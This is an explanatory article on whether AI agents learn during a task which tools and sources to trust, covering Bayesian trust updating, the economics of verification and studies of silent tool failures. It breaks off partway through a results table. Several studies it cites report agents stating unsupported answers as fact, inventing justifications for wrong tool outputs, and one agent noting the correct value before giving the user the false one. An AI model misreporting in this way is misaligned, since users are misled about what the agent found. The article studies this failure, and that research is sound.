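# Can AI agents learn within an episode which tools and sources to trust?

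## What does it mean to learn within an episode which sources to trust?

An AI agent is a large language model (LLM) that works on a task in steps, calling outside software and reading the results before it acts again. Anthropic's guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". The tools include search engines, programs that run code, and other agents. Each tool or document the agent uses is a source, meaning something that gives the agent information and may be wrong. People who rely on fallible sources keep rough track of which ones have been wrong before. Researchers have begun to test whether agents do the same within a single task, without retraining.

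### Tool calls, context and learning with fixed weights

*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) defines a tool as a function the model can call, together with a description and a specification of its inputs and outputs. A call returns either a value of the specified type or a failure message, but the value is not guaranteed to be true. For example, a search tool that should return a date can return the wrong date and still meet its specification, and the agent sees no sign of an error. A wrong output that looks normal and comes with no error message is a silent failure.

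To use a tool, the model writes a request, such as the name of a search tool and a query. The surrounding software runs the tool and adds the result to a growing text, called the context, which the model reads before writing its next step. The context contains the instructions, the user's messages, the tool descriptions, and the requests and results so far. All of it must fit into the context window, the most text the model can take in at once. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares the window to a working memory and gives its size as up to a million tokens (words or pieces of words), depending on the model.

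Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input text into output, and ordinary use doesn't change them. An agent draws its next action from a probability distribution π(action | C; θ), where C is the context (the input text) and θ is the weights. In-context learning occurs when relevant information added to C changes this distribution while θ stays constant. When the context gains a record of the model's own actions and their rewards, researchers call this in-context reinforcement learning. *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026) describes it as a way to avoid continuous parameter updates.

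*LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners* (Monea, Bosselut and colleagues, 2024) gave an early demonstration of learning within an episode. Models sorted banking queries into 77 categories and were told after each attempt only whether they were right. One small model, Qwen2.5-7B, went from 6.2% accuracy to 72.2% without any change to its weights. The gains almost disappeared when the experimenters removed or inverted the rewards, so they came from the feedback rather than from exposure to the queries. Failures proved hard to use, though. The 72.2% came from a method that put only past successes into the context, and the simplest method, which also included failures, did not learn effectively. This is a problem for learning which sources to trust, because an agent must also learn to rely less on a source after it fails. But these were small models answering without written reasoning,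 and current agents reason at length before they act.

An episode here is one continuous run in which the agent's weights do not change and anything it learns is kept only in its context or its notes. An episode may contain many questions, rounds or games.

### Twenty questions and two search tools

Suppose an agent has to answer twenty questions about old bridges, such as when each one opened. It has two search tools, North and South. North returns the right date nine times in ten and South six times in ten. These probabilities are the tools' reliability on this kind of question, and the agent does not know them. On question 3, North returns 1932 and South returns 1923. The agent makes an extra call to the county archive, which gives 1932. Checking a source's output by independent means is called verification, and it usually takes extra work. By question 15 the context contains a track record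 for both tools, and an agent that had learned from it would rely less on South for questions 16 to 20. An agent's reliance on a source is the degree to which the source's output determines what the agent does.

For South's mistake on question 3 to improve the agent's decision on question 16, the agent has to notice the mistake, attribute it to South, revise its estimate of South's reliability, and act on the new estimate. It can fail at any of these steps.

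South's errors are hard to notice because its wrong dates look like North's right ones. The agent needs some outside sign, such as a disagreement between the tools, a clash with what the model already knows, a later step that fails, or a correction from the user. Sometimes even that sign is indirect. In *Trust Between AI Agents*, Chen (2026) placed three copies of a model in an escape game with a scripted partner whose errors the experimenter controlled. The copies never saw the partner's answers, though they could pay a coin to see its puzzle and solve it themselves. They had to infer that something was wrong when team members endorsed conflicting solutions, or when a teammate tried a password and died.

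Once the agent knows that an answer was wrong, it still has to work out what caused the error. If it added up construction costs from both tools and the user rejects the total, the error could have come from North, South, the agent's own arithmetic or a badly worded query. In Chen's game, after one early failure, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro aimed their checks at the partner who had erred, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 spread theirs over the whole team. The Claude models could have failed to identify that partner, or they could equally have identified it and become more careful with everyone. Their behaviour alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

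Revision uses a correctly assigned error to update the agent's estimate of a source's reliability. One wrong date out of one is weak evidence, and six out of fifteen is much stronger. The next section uses probability theory to show exactly how much each should change the estimate. The estimate also has to match the kind of information the agent needs. South may be poor on dates and excellent on engineers' names, in which case a single overall score would mislead the agent about both. A hidden shift, such as South's operator repairing it overnight without telling anyone, can also make its old record out of date.

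An agent can correctly judge which source is more reliable and still not act on that judgment. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) gave 13 models scenarios in which two sources disagreed and one had the better record. When asked directly, Qwen3.8-27B identified the better source 99.5% of the time, but its final choices did not change at all when the experimenters swapped the two records. GPT-6 Sol identified the better source every time, and its choices reversed completely after the swap. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) found reasoning traces in which an agent questioned a false tool result, wrote down the correct value, and then gave the user the false one. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) points out that detecting bad feedback is also of little use to an agent with no dependable fallback.

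A wrong answer to question 16 does not show which of the four failures occurred. Telling them apart requires separate measurements. Zhang and colleagues therefore asked in separate contexts which source was better and which claim to accept, so that the answer to one could not prompt the other. The four steps are a way to classify behaviour and may not correspond to stages in a model's computation.

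### Trust from training, from the prompt and from the run

Agents rarely start an episode neutral about sources. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) had 12 models search the web for products, hotels and papers, and compared listings that met the same requirements and appeared at the same position on the page. Ten of the 12 favoured Booking.com, and half avoided Expedia. The study also paired listings from favoured and disfavoured sites where one met one requirement fewer than the other. When the agent chose just one of the two, it chose the worse listing a median of 68% of the time if that listing came from the favoured site, and 2% if it came from the disfavoured site. Choosing a hotel is different from believing a claim, but the preference did depend on the source's name, since relabelling an identical listing with a favoured site made agents more likely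 to choose it.

Song and colleagues also created such a preference for one site by training models on pairs of better and worse items in which that site supplied the better item more often. Large-scale training may create similar preferences by accident. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) found that models with strong preferences rank sources in much the same order, possibly because they share so much training text from the web. Developers also deliberately shape what a model trusts at the start of a run. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), the company's account of how it wants its models to behave, allows Claude to trust a well-established programming tool "unless there's clear evidence it is faulty" and asks it to be sceptical of unreliable websites. The exception for clear evidence leaves room for Claude to revise its trust in a tool during a run.

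A developer can also state in the prompt that South is unreliable, so the agent doesn't have to learn this itself. Yang and colleagues attached reliability labels to search results, and a "Low" label made every model they tested less likely to adopt false content, though it only partly solved the problem. Models do not always give stated reliability much weight. In the conflicts constructed for *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (2026), models followed the more recent evidence more consistently than the evidence marked as reliable.

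Trust learned during the run has to come from what happens in the episode, but the other two kinds can look the same. If the model favoured North's name before question 1, it will still favour North on question 16, and because North is the better tool, the model's score will look like the result of experience. Ye's experiment guards against this by giving all the tools neutral descriptions, so the model can find out which group works only by calling them.

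### Described and experienced history

An agent can get a source's track record in two ways. In a described history, the experimenter writes the record into the prompt, either as a summary ("North was right in 14 of 15 cases") or as a list of past questions and answers. In an experienced history, the agent builds up the record through its own calls, as in the bridge example. Most experimenters find described histories easier to control, and the scenarios of Zhang and colleagues use them, but the results may not carry over to an agent at work.

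People often choose differently when they learn the odds from experience than when they read them, a difference psychologists call the description–experience gap. Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, review the finding that people who learn from repeated choices act as if rare events were less likely than they are. Prospect theory, the standard account of how people choose when they read the odds, predicts the opposite. The difference would matter for a tool that is nearly always right but occasionally makes a disastrous error.

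Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, looked for a related gap in 20 models. They presented each gamble either as stated odds, such as a 70% chance of $100, or as a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs. Frontier reasoning models such as GPT-5.1 chose much as an ideal payoff-maximiser would in both formats, though Gemini 2.5 Pro shifted more between them. Conversational models and most of the smaller open reasoning models strayed far from that ideal when they saw the list. Part of the gap may be sampling error, since 20 payoffs need not match the stated odds; in the paper's example, a 70% gamble pays out 15 times in 20. A more serious limit is that the experimenters simulated the lists. No model had made the choices recorded there, so the study shows a difference in behaviour between two forms of described history.

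Horowitz and Plonsky tested models in conditions closer to real experience. GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash chose between two options 100 times and saw both payoffs after each choice. In some runs, past outcomes appeared only in the running conversation. In others, the experimenters restated the whole history before every choice. In one task, option B paid 8 whenever option A paid 6, and otherwise both paid nothing. Gemini chose B in 96% of trials with the restated history and in 67% with only the running conversation. GPT-4o mini's figures were 77% and 59%. These results show that the same facts can affect a model's choices differently depending on how they are presented in the context. However, restating the history did not help in every task, and both models date from 2024, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about current agents.

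Another reason to expect a difference is that a described record comes with the errors already found and assigned to their sources, so it tests revision and action but not noticing or attribution. A working agent's choices also affect what it sees. If it stops calling South after question 5, it will never find out that South has improved. It may also lose part of its record, because many systems replace the earlier part of a conversation with a summary when it nears the limit of the context window (compaction). Raw tool results are evidence about the tool, but Anthropic's guide recommends clearing old ones as one of the safest ways to save space, suggesting that an agent has no need to see them again. If a summary keeps "the bridge opened in 1932" but drops "South returned 1923", the agent loses the evidence that South was wrong.

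A model that uses a written track record well may still fail when it has to assemble the record itself. Conversely, an agent that keeps using a bad tool may simply not have noticed the tool's failures, even though it could use a record of them if it had one.

### What counts as evidence of learning

Many experiments on unreliable tools alter one result and record whether the agent repeats the error. Yang and colleagues use this design with 14 models. It measures how much the agent trusts a source it has no history with, so it cannot show learning. Comparing early and late questions is not enough by itself to show learning either. If the agent accepts South's answer on question 2 but rejects its answer on question 16, the later answer may just have been less plausible, or the agent may become less likely to accept answers from any source as a run goes on.

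Evidence of learning requires that later reliance depend on the earlier record while the current output stays the same. In the bridge example, one would take two copies of the episode up to question 15 and exchange the tools' records in one of them. On question 16 both copies receive identical answers, with North and South in conflict. If the agent sides with whichever tool has the better record, the record made the difference. Zhang and colleagues put this as a subtraction:

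Δ = P(agent accepts B's claim | B has the better record) − P(agent accepts B's claim | A has the better record)

If the agent accepts B's claim in 80% of runs in the first case and 30% in the second, Δ is 50 percentage points. An agent that ignores the record has a Δ of zero, no matter how often it is right.

Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Context Learning*, reverse the test by keeping the peers' histories fixed and changing their current answers. The peer who was always right now gives a wrong answer, and the peer who was always wrong gives a right one. An agent that relies on the record should trust the previously reliable peer, so its accuracy should fall sharply. The accuracy of the small models they trained mostly held steady, which Zhou and colleagues interpret as a sign that the models made little use of history. That inference is weaker than it looks, because a model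 that can solve the problem unaided, or spot the flaw in a peer's reasoning, would also stay accurate and would be right to disregard the record. Swapping the peers' records instead avoids this problem, as long as nothing else in the context shows which peer is right.

A history the agent has experienced is harder to swap for another, because editing the transcript turns it into a history the agent has only been told about. Ye instead gives several runs the same beginning and then splits them, changing the working tools in some branches and keeping them the same in a control branch. Chen compares each model with a copy of itself that has no memory of earlier games, and counts only games in which the scripted partner was right. Both also measure a decision the agent makes before it sees the current answer, such as which tool to call or whether to pay for a check, so the answer's plausibility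 cannot explain the choice.

The change in reliance also has to apply to the right source. An agent that double-checks North and South equally after South's mistakes has learned to be careful, but it still does not know which tool to use. An agent can also respond to the record but change its reliance by the wrong amount. For example, an agent that stops using North for good after a single mistake loses its better tool.

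## How should an ideal learner update its trust in a source?

An ideal learner starts with specific beliefs about its sources and changes them exactly as much as the evidence warrants. Bayes' rule determines that amount by multiplying the belief in each possibility by how well that possibility predicted the evidence, then rescaling the results to add up to one. An agent can behave well without computing anything like this. Experimenters can use the calculation as a standard for comparison and to work out what they have to know before calling an agent's behaviour wrong.

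### Counting successes and failures

In the simplest case, a source has a fixed reliability and the learner finds out after each answer whether it was right. The reliability is an unknown number between 0 and 1. The learner represents its uncertainty about that number with a Beta distribution, a curve over the possible values with two parameters, α and β. It adds 1 to α for every right answer and 1 to β for every wrong one. The mean of the curve, α/(α + β), is the learner's probability that the next answer will be right.

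The values of α and β before any evidence arrives express the learner's starting belief, or prior. If both equal 1, every reliability is equally likely at the start (a uniform prior), and after r right answers and s wrong ones the estimate is:

estimated reliability = (r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

*The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) proposed this formula for rating traders in online marketplaces. Seven right answers out of eight give 8/10, or 0.8, and three out of eight give 4/10, or 0.4. The prior pulls scores towards 0.5, more strongly when the record is short, so a single right answer gives 0.67 rather than 1. Three right answers out of three give 0.8, the same as seven out of eight, but a wrong answer next would lower the shorter record's score to 0.67 and the longer one's only to 0.73.

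Suppose the 0.8 source and the 0.4 source disagree on a yes-or-no question. Either the better source is right and the other wrong, which has probability 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, or the reverse is true, which has probability 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. Given that they disagree, the better source is right with probability 0.48/(0.48 + 0.08), or about 0.86. This is higher than 0.8 because the weaker source is right less than half the time, so its disagreement is mild evidence for the better source's answer.

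Opening dates are different, because two sources can disagree and both be wrong. If North (reliability 0.9) and South (0.6) return different dates for a bridge, North is right with probability 0.78, South is right with probability 0.13, and both are wrong with probability 0.09. The conflict should therefore lower the learner's confidence in North's date from 0.9 to 0.78.

### How much the prior matters

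Suppose a learner already believes one source is 80% reliable and knows a rival source is 70% reliable. If its belief about the first source is equivalent to 10 observations (α = 8, β = 2), one failure lowers the estimate to 0.73 and a second lowers it to 0.67, so the learner should switch after two straight failures. If that belief is equivalent to 100 observations (α = 80, β = 20), the estimate is still just above 0.70 after 14 straight failures, and the learner should switch after the 15th.

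Two ideal learners can update at different speeds on the same evidence if one starts with a stronger prior. An experimenter who watches an agent call a broken tool five times in a row therefore can't conclude that it is updating too slowly without some idea of how strong its prior was. Training may give a model a prior equivalent to hundreds of observations about a well-known tool and almost none about a tool it has never seen. Experimenters can reduce this problem by describing tools neutrally and by using long records, because enough evidence eventually outweighs any such prior.

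The shape of the prior matters as well. A Beta prior with a single peak suits a source that makes scattered mistakes, such as a hurried researcher, but software is often either working or broken. Suppose a learner thinks a tool has a 95% chance of working, in which case it is right 99% of the time, and a 5% chance of being broken, in which case it is right 5% of the time. The learner expects a right answer with probability 0.94. After one failure, the tool is probably broken, and the probability of a right answer drops to 0.21. One success after that raises it to 0.80. A learner with this prior should abandon a tool after a single error and return to it almost as readily, which would look erratic to someone who expected gradual change.

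*Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) describes a stricter model that Bovens and Hartmann developed in philosophy. In this model, a reliable source never errs and an unreliable one answers at random, so a source that gives conflicting answers to the same question must be unreliable.

### Weighing sources against each other

With more than two sources, the learner needs a way to add up their answers. For yes-or-no questions, Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, worked out the best rule. Each source votes with a trust weight equal to the logarithm of its odds of being right:

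weight = log( p / (1 − p) )

The weights are logarithms because independent pieces of evidence multiply the odds, and adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying. Using natural logarithms, a 90% source has a weight of 2.20, a 60% source 0.41, and a source that guesses has zero. A source that is usually wrong has a negative weight, so its "yes" counts as evidence for "no". One 90% source narrowly outweighs five 60% sources that all disagree with it, but six would narrowly outweigh it. A simple majority vote would wrongly side with the five.

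The rule requires the sources' true reliabilities, but the learner has only estimates. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, point out that no rule based on the track record alone is best for every possible set of reliabilities. Using the raw success rate would also give infinite weight to a source that has been right on its only question. A Beta(α, β) prior solves both problems. For a source with k right answers out of m, the best weight is then log((α + k)/(β + m − k)). With a uniform prior, one right answer out of one gives log 2, or 0.69, and seven out of eight gives log 4, or 1.39.

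Some sources also report how sure they are. Dietrich's *General representation of epistemically optimal procedures* extends the result to such reports, including degrees of belief. A report's weight then depends on how much more likely the source is to give that exact report when the correct answer is yes than when it is no, so a source gains no extra weight by reporting 99% confidence in every answer.

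All of this assumes that sources err independently, which Berend and Kontorovich call the only truly restrictive assumption in the standard setting. Suppose six websites, each 60% reliable, contradict one 90% source. If the websites are independent, they are right with probability 0.56. If five of them copied the sixth, they amount to a single 60% report, and the 90% source is right with probability 0.86. A learner that overlooked the copying would side with the websites and usually be wrong. Jøsang and Ismail accordingly rule out counting the same feedback about a trader twice.

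Copying is often hard to see. Two search tools can draw on one index, and two agents built on the same model are likely to make some of the same mistakes. Shared errors are the best clue. Two good sources will often give the same correct date without copying, so agreement on correct dates is weak evidence of copying. Two independent sources would rarely give the same wrong date, because there are many possible wrong dates.

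### Sources that change

Counting every past answer equally makes sense only if the source stays the same. ElSalamouny et al. (2009) note that the Beta model assigns each partner a single probability of success that never changes. If a source's reliability shifts without the learner knowing, a long record makes the learner slower to adjust. In one of Jøsang and Ismail's worked examples, a trader receives 25 good reports and then 25 bad ones, and a system that counts them all equally ends up rating the trader exactly neutral.

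Their remedy is a forgetting factor, λ, between 0 and 1. When new feedback arrives, the learner multiplies the old counts of successes and failures by λ before adding the new result. With λ = 0.9, the most recent result has a weight of 1, the one before it 0.9, and the one before that 0.81. The same trader would then fall below neutral after seven bad reports.

Because the learner forgets, its record at λ = 0.9 never amounts to more than ten observations, so the estimate stays noisy and can't rise above 0.92 even for a perfect source. At λ = 0, the learner remembers only the last result, and the estimate never goes above 0.67. The best value of λ depends on how often sources change, which the learner usually has to guess. A low λ also lets a dishonest source regain trust quickly, which an adversary can exploit.

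A learner that knows how a source changes can do better than uniform forgetting. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) built 324 scenarios with fully stated rules and computed the best action at every step. In one scenario, an agent assigns three jobs to a partner. The first and third jobs are of type X and the second is of type Y. The partner has a 70% chance of being good at a given type of job. It succeeds 90% of the time if it is good at that type and 30% of the time if it is weak. After the first job, a software change creates a 40% chance that the partner's ability at X (good or weak) is redrawn at random.

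If the first job succeeds, the probability that the partner is good at X rises from 0.70 to 0.875. The software change lowers it to 0.6 × 0.875 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.725, so the third job would succeed with probability 0.735. Failure costs 12, so delegating the third job has an expected cost of 3.18. The agent should therefore delegate rather than pay 3.50 for a guaranteed backup. If the first job fails, the same steps give an expected cost of 5.88, so the agent should buy the backup. The result of the second job should not affect this decision, because the partner's ability at Y is independent of its ability at X.

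A learner that expects sources to change should also let their records fade with time, even when it has stopped using them. Jøsang and Ismail's record fades only when new feedback comes in, so a trader nobody deals with keeps its old rating. With λ = 0.9 per round, the estimated reliability of a source that was right three times out of eight rises from 0.40 to 0.46 after twenty unused rounds, and the record behind that estimate shrinks from eight observations to about one.

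Whether the learner should try a neglected source again depends on how much of the task is left. Suppose its current tool is 70% reliable and a neglected one has a 20% chance of having been repaired to 95%. Switching to a repaired tool would gain 0.25 right answers per question, so a test that showed for certain whether the tool had been repaired would gain, on average, 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05 right answers for each remaining question. If running the test loses the equivalent of half a right answer, it is worthwhile only when more than ten questions remain. Near the end of an episode, the learner should not retest the neglected tool, even if it may have improved.

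A learner can test its sources through ordinary work if it divides the work so that it can see each source's results. In another of Chu and Huang's scenarios, an agent can book routes from two advisers at once or rely on one of them. Booking both has a slightly lower cost at first (1.837 against 1.860) but shows only whether at least one route worked. Relying on one adviser shows whether that adviser was right, which lowers the expected cost over the three rounds from 9.28 to 8.68. Learning was worth an immediate loss like this in 15 scenarios. GPT-5.6 Sol made the better first choice in all 15, Claude Sonnet 5 in one and Claude Haiku 4.5 in none.

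### When verification pays

Let an error cost 10 and let a check that finds and repairs any error cost 1. Without a check, the learner expects to lose 10 × (1 − p), where p is the source's reliability. The check pays when this is more than 1, so the learner should check only sources that are less than 90% reliable. In general:

check if (1 − p) × cost of an error > cost of the check

Suppose each check incurs a loss of 1. A source that is 85% reliable is then worth checking when an error incurs a loss of 10, but not when it incurs a loss of 5. How often an agent checks is therefore a poor measure of its trust unless these losses are known. If a check catches only half of the errors, and an error incurs a loss of 10, the reliability below which checking is worthwhile falls from 90% to 80%.

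A check can also be worthwhile because it gives the learner information about the source. Suppose that checking an answer is worthwhile for that answer alone only when the source's estimated reliability is below 0.90. A source with 22 right answers out of 23 has an estimate of 0.92, which is above this threshold. But if a check revealed an error, the estimate would fall to 0.88, and the learner would start to check later answers. If the record were ten times as long, no single check could bring the estimate below 0.90, so an ideal learner tends to check new sources more than familiar ones. It should still check a familiar source occasionally if the source might change, because a learner that never checks will miss silent failures.

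Information from a test is valuable only if it could change a later decision. Chu and Huang measured this value as how much a test reduces expected later costs, before subtracting its fee. In one scenario, a test cost 0.30 and had an expected saving of 0.046, yet all of the seven models they studied except GPT-5.6 Sol bought it. Across the 32 scenarios in which the agent should have skipped testing, the models bought 108 tests, 61 of which could not have saved anything. Those 61 tests would have made the models' beliefs about their partners more accurate without changing what the models should do.

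GPT-5.6 Sol chose a best action at all three stages in 314 of the 324 scenarios, so a current model can come close to the ideal. However, the prompts included the possible states, the probabilities and the costs, which an agent with real tools has to guess.

### Estimating reliability without answers

An agent often has no archive to consult and no user to correct it, but it can still get some information from how frequently its sources agree. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rate from several observers' entries in patient records, even when nobody knows the true values. The method uses the current error rates to estimate the true answers, then uses those answers to estimate the error rates again, and repeats until the estimates settle.

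A learner can work out the reliability of three independent sources from how often they agree on yes-or-no questions, without seeing the correct answers. If a source is right with probability p, its edge is 2p − 1, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfection. For any two sources, the rate of agreement minus the rate of disagreement equals the product of their edges. Sources with reliabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 have edges of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2, so the three products are 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12. From these products alone, the learner can calculate that the first source's edge is the square root of 0.48 × 0.16 / 0.12, or 0.8, so its reliability is 0.9. Two sources would not be enough, because they give one product and two unknowns.

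Agreement rates can't show whether most sources are better or worse than chance, however much data the learner has. Sources with reliabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 would agree with each other exactly as often as sources with reliabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. The learner therefore has to assume that its sources are mostly better than chance, which is usually reasonable.

Copies distort this calculation more than they distort a vote. Suppose two of the three sources are copies of a single source that is right 60% of the time, and the third is independent and right 90% of the time. The copies always agree with each other, so the calculation estimates their reliability at 100%. It estimates the third source's reliability at 58%, because that is how often that source agrees with the copies.

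Short records also make it hard to estimate how often sources agree. In the example with three independent sources, the first and third agree on 58% of questions and the second and third on 56%. Over twenty questions, each of these rates has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, so an agent could not tell them apart within a task as short as the bridge example. Agreement on open questions such as dates is more informative, since independent sources seldom make the same error.

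### Distrusting whoever disagrees

A learner can also check a source's claims against what the learner already believes. For example, a learner that knows the Brooklyn Bridge was standing in 1900 should trust a tool less if the tool dates the bridge to 2003. *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* (von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn, 2019) calls this belief-based updating. In outcome-based updating, by contrast, the learner eventually finds out the answer.

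How well it works depends on how good the learner's beliefs are. In *Towards Group Learning* (2022), a judge estimates an expert's competence by how often the two expect to agree on yes-or-no questions. With a judge of reliability p_j and an expert of reliability p_e, the rate is:

agreement = p_j × p_e + (1 − p_j)(1 − p_e)

A judge who is right 60% of the time agrees with a 90% expert on 58% of questions and with a 60% expert on 52%. This ranks the experts correctly, but a 30-point difference in accuracy becomes a 6-point difference in agreement. A judge who guesses agrees with everyone half the time and learns nothing about which expert is better. A judge who is right only 40% of the time agrees more often with the worse expert (48% against 42%) and so ranks the two in the wrong order.

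The learner should also update its own belief in response to the source's answer. An influential model by the philosopher Olsson, examined by both von Sydow and colleagues and Merdes and colleagues, updates belief and trust together. Suppose a learner is 80% sure that a bridge opened before 1930 and gives a source a reliability of 2/3, with α = 2 and β = 1. If the source answers that the bridge opened later, the probability that it is right is 1/3. The learner's confidence in the earlier date falls from 80% to 67%, and its trust in the source falls from 0.67 to 0.58. Trust would have fallen to 0.50 if the learner had confirmed that the source was wrong, so disagreement alone lowers trust less than a confirmed error does.

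Repeating this update goes wrong when the learner is very confident. Suppose it is 99% sure of the earlier date, and the source contradicts it with three fresh reports on the same question. The first contradiction lowers its confidence to 98.0%, and the second leaves it there. By then, its trust in the source has fallen to 0.41, below the level of guessing, so it treats the source's reports as evidence for the opposite. The third contradiction therefore raises its confidence to 98.6%. If the bridge really did open later, this source can no longer correct the learner, even though the learner used Bayes' rule at every step.

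In simulations by von Sydow and colleagues, networks of 50 such learners sometimes split into camps with opposite beliefs, even though all were looking for the same truth and had no motive to favour a side. Learners who updated their trust and talked to each other reached the truth faster at first but did worse later, because some groups never reached it.

Merdes and colleagues compared learners that updated their trust in a source with learners that kept it fixed at 0.66. Each learner received ten reports from one source about one proposition. Both kinds made nearly the same errors, and neither learned to recognize a source that consistently reported the opposite of the truth. This was a hard test, because ten reports about a single proposition give a learner almost nothing to check the source against. An agent at work usually asks about many things and sometimes finds out that an answer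 was wrong.

Part of the damage arises because Olsson's model, as these simulations apply it, treats the learner's belief and its trust as separate before each new report. The two are linked after the first report, because if the bridge opened later then the source is probably good. Merdes and colleagues point out that an optimal learner would consider all the reports together. In the example above, that calculation gives 98.0%, 97.1% and 96.1% after one, two and three contradictions, so the learner keeps moving towards the source's answer. An agent could in principle do this while the earlier reports stay in its context. However, Merdes and colleagues note that even with this calculation, the final belief depends heavily on how much the learner trusted the source at the start.

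The simulated learners' trust in their sources also became more accurate when Merdes and colleagues told them how often propositions of that kind were true, at least when most such propositions were true or most were false. Their beliefs about the propositions improved much less. In *How good is your evidence and how would you know?*, Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2018) found conditions in which no strategy for judging the quality of evidence helps.

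The best remedy is feedback that comes from neither the source nor the learner. The learner then needs a reason to trust the feedback too. Von Sydow and colleagues raise this regress, and their practical answer is that by ordinary standards some outcomes are much better known than the reports about them. The feedback need not be perfect, because the learner can allow for its mistakes. If an archive with 95% accuracy contradicts a source with 60% accuracy on a yes-or-no question, the source is wrong with probability 0.93, and the learner should record 0.93 of a failure instead of a whole one.

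*Mechanisms of mistrust* (Schulz, Streicher and colleagues, 2025) measured how much imperfect feedback impairs learning about sources. Learners judged imaginary news stations, some helpful, some random, some biased and some that usually pointed to the wrong answer. In one version, they found out the truth after every report. In the other, they saw only the votes of five independent experts, each right 75% of the time, which made the majority right about 90% of the time. An ideal Bayesian learner performed almost as well with the panel as with the truth, and reached a high level within about 14 of the 28 reports from each station. The gap between the two versions was considerably larger for human participants.

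The panel was useful because its errors were independent of the stations' errors. An LLM agent can't assume that independence when it compares a search result with what it already believes. It may have learned the date of a bridge from the same web pages that the search tool now returns, in which case the two agree partly because they share a source.

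## Do agents notice when a tool returns a wrong answer?

An agent can lower its trust in a tool after a failure only if it detects the failure. Some failures come with an error message, such as "permission denied", and the agent just has to read it. Other failures are silent, so the agent has to work out from the content of the result that something is wrong.

Error messages can mislead too. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) describes timeouts that reach the agent after the service has already carried out the request. An agent that then retries a payment may pay twice.

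### Error messages and silent failures

In an early test, Sun, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Tools Fail*, gave five models 300 arithmetic problems, each with a calculator output that had a wrong digit, extra or missing digits, or the wrong sign. The models tended to copy the wrong output, often with an invented justification. A one-line warning that the tool could be wrong raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 46% to 81% when it reasoned step by step, and GPT-4's from 86% to 89%. The models rejected an output more often when more of its characters were wrong, and the size of the numerical error mattered less.

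Those models had only a single output to consider. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) tested six models on 24 longer tasks, such as booking travel or managing files. Each run contained at most one fault. Three of the four kinds of fault produced an error message, and the fourth changed a result without one, for example by shifting a number by 20% to 60% or dropping an item from a list. Another model, which was not told whether a fault had occurred, then judged from the agent's next message whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

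Agents reported 91.3% of the faults with error messages and 58.8% of the silent ones. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of the runs where the call had worked. If they would have reported that same share of silent faults without detecting them, they detected about 44% of the silent faults (32.0 points out of the remaining 73.2). This may be an underestimate, because an agent that noticed an error without mentioning it counted as having missed it.

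Kraishan also told two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 to check briefly after every call whether the result was what they expected. The models' detection rate for silent failures barely changed, from 60.6% to 59.6%. Sun and colleagues' warning may have worked better because they told their models that the tool could be wrong, or because those models were not in the middle of a longer plan.

Incomplete data is especially hard to detect. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, gave four agents tasks involving files, databases and web requests. When a tool returned only part of the data, the agents stated a wrong or unsupported answer as fact in 38.3% of runs. One agent reported total revenue of 32,000 instead of 48,750 because it had added up only half the rows. When the system denied access to a file, the agents reported the problem or gave no result in 78.1%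 of runs. In a follow-up that changed only what the tool returned at the same point in the same tasks, agents gave wrong answers in 35.2% of runs with partial data and 16.0% of runs with an explicit denial.

Telling agents never to invent values reduced wrong answers when a tool returned an explicit error, but not when it returned partial data (38% without the instruction, 40% with it). Kaynar and colleagues point out that such an instruction can't help an agent that hasn't noticed data is missing. Written reasoning did help with partial data, and removing it raised wrong answers to 52%. However, the three reasoning models Kraishan tested noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than ordinary versions from the same families, mostly because of one pair.

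### How often agents adopt a false result

Yang and colleagues measured how often silent errors end up in the agent's final answer. They tested 14 models with three tools.

For web search, the models answered 418 factual questions, and another model rewrote the search results to support a wrong answer. Some wrong answers were plausible, such as a former German chancellor in place of the current one. Others were taken from a different question, such as "11" for the chancellor's name, and others were made up, such as a politician called Teslan Fengrave.

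The second tool was a sub-agent, another agent that does part of the work. It returned summaries of papers and novels without the original texts. The experimenters either replaced a main claim in each summary with a false one or added a false claim. The models used the third tool, a code runner, to solve 300 arithmetic problems. The experimenters multiplied or divided every number in the code runner's output by a fixed factor, and reversed the sign in half of the problems.

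The adoption rate is the share of runs in which the agent's final answer contains the false content, among runs where the tool returned it. The override rate is the adoption rate on questions that the model gets right without a tool in at least two of three attempts. The table gives the averages for the 14 models.

| Tool | False content | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Plausible wrong answer | 68.0% | 56.4% |
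| Search | Invented name or implausible number | 36.9% | 26.8% |
| Search | Answer to a different question | 12.6% | 6.6% |
| Sub-agent | False claim in place of a true one | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Sub-agent | Extra false claim | 27.3% | 19.9% |
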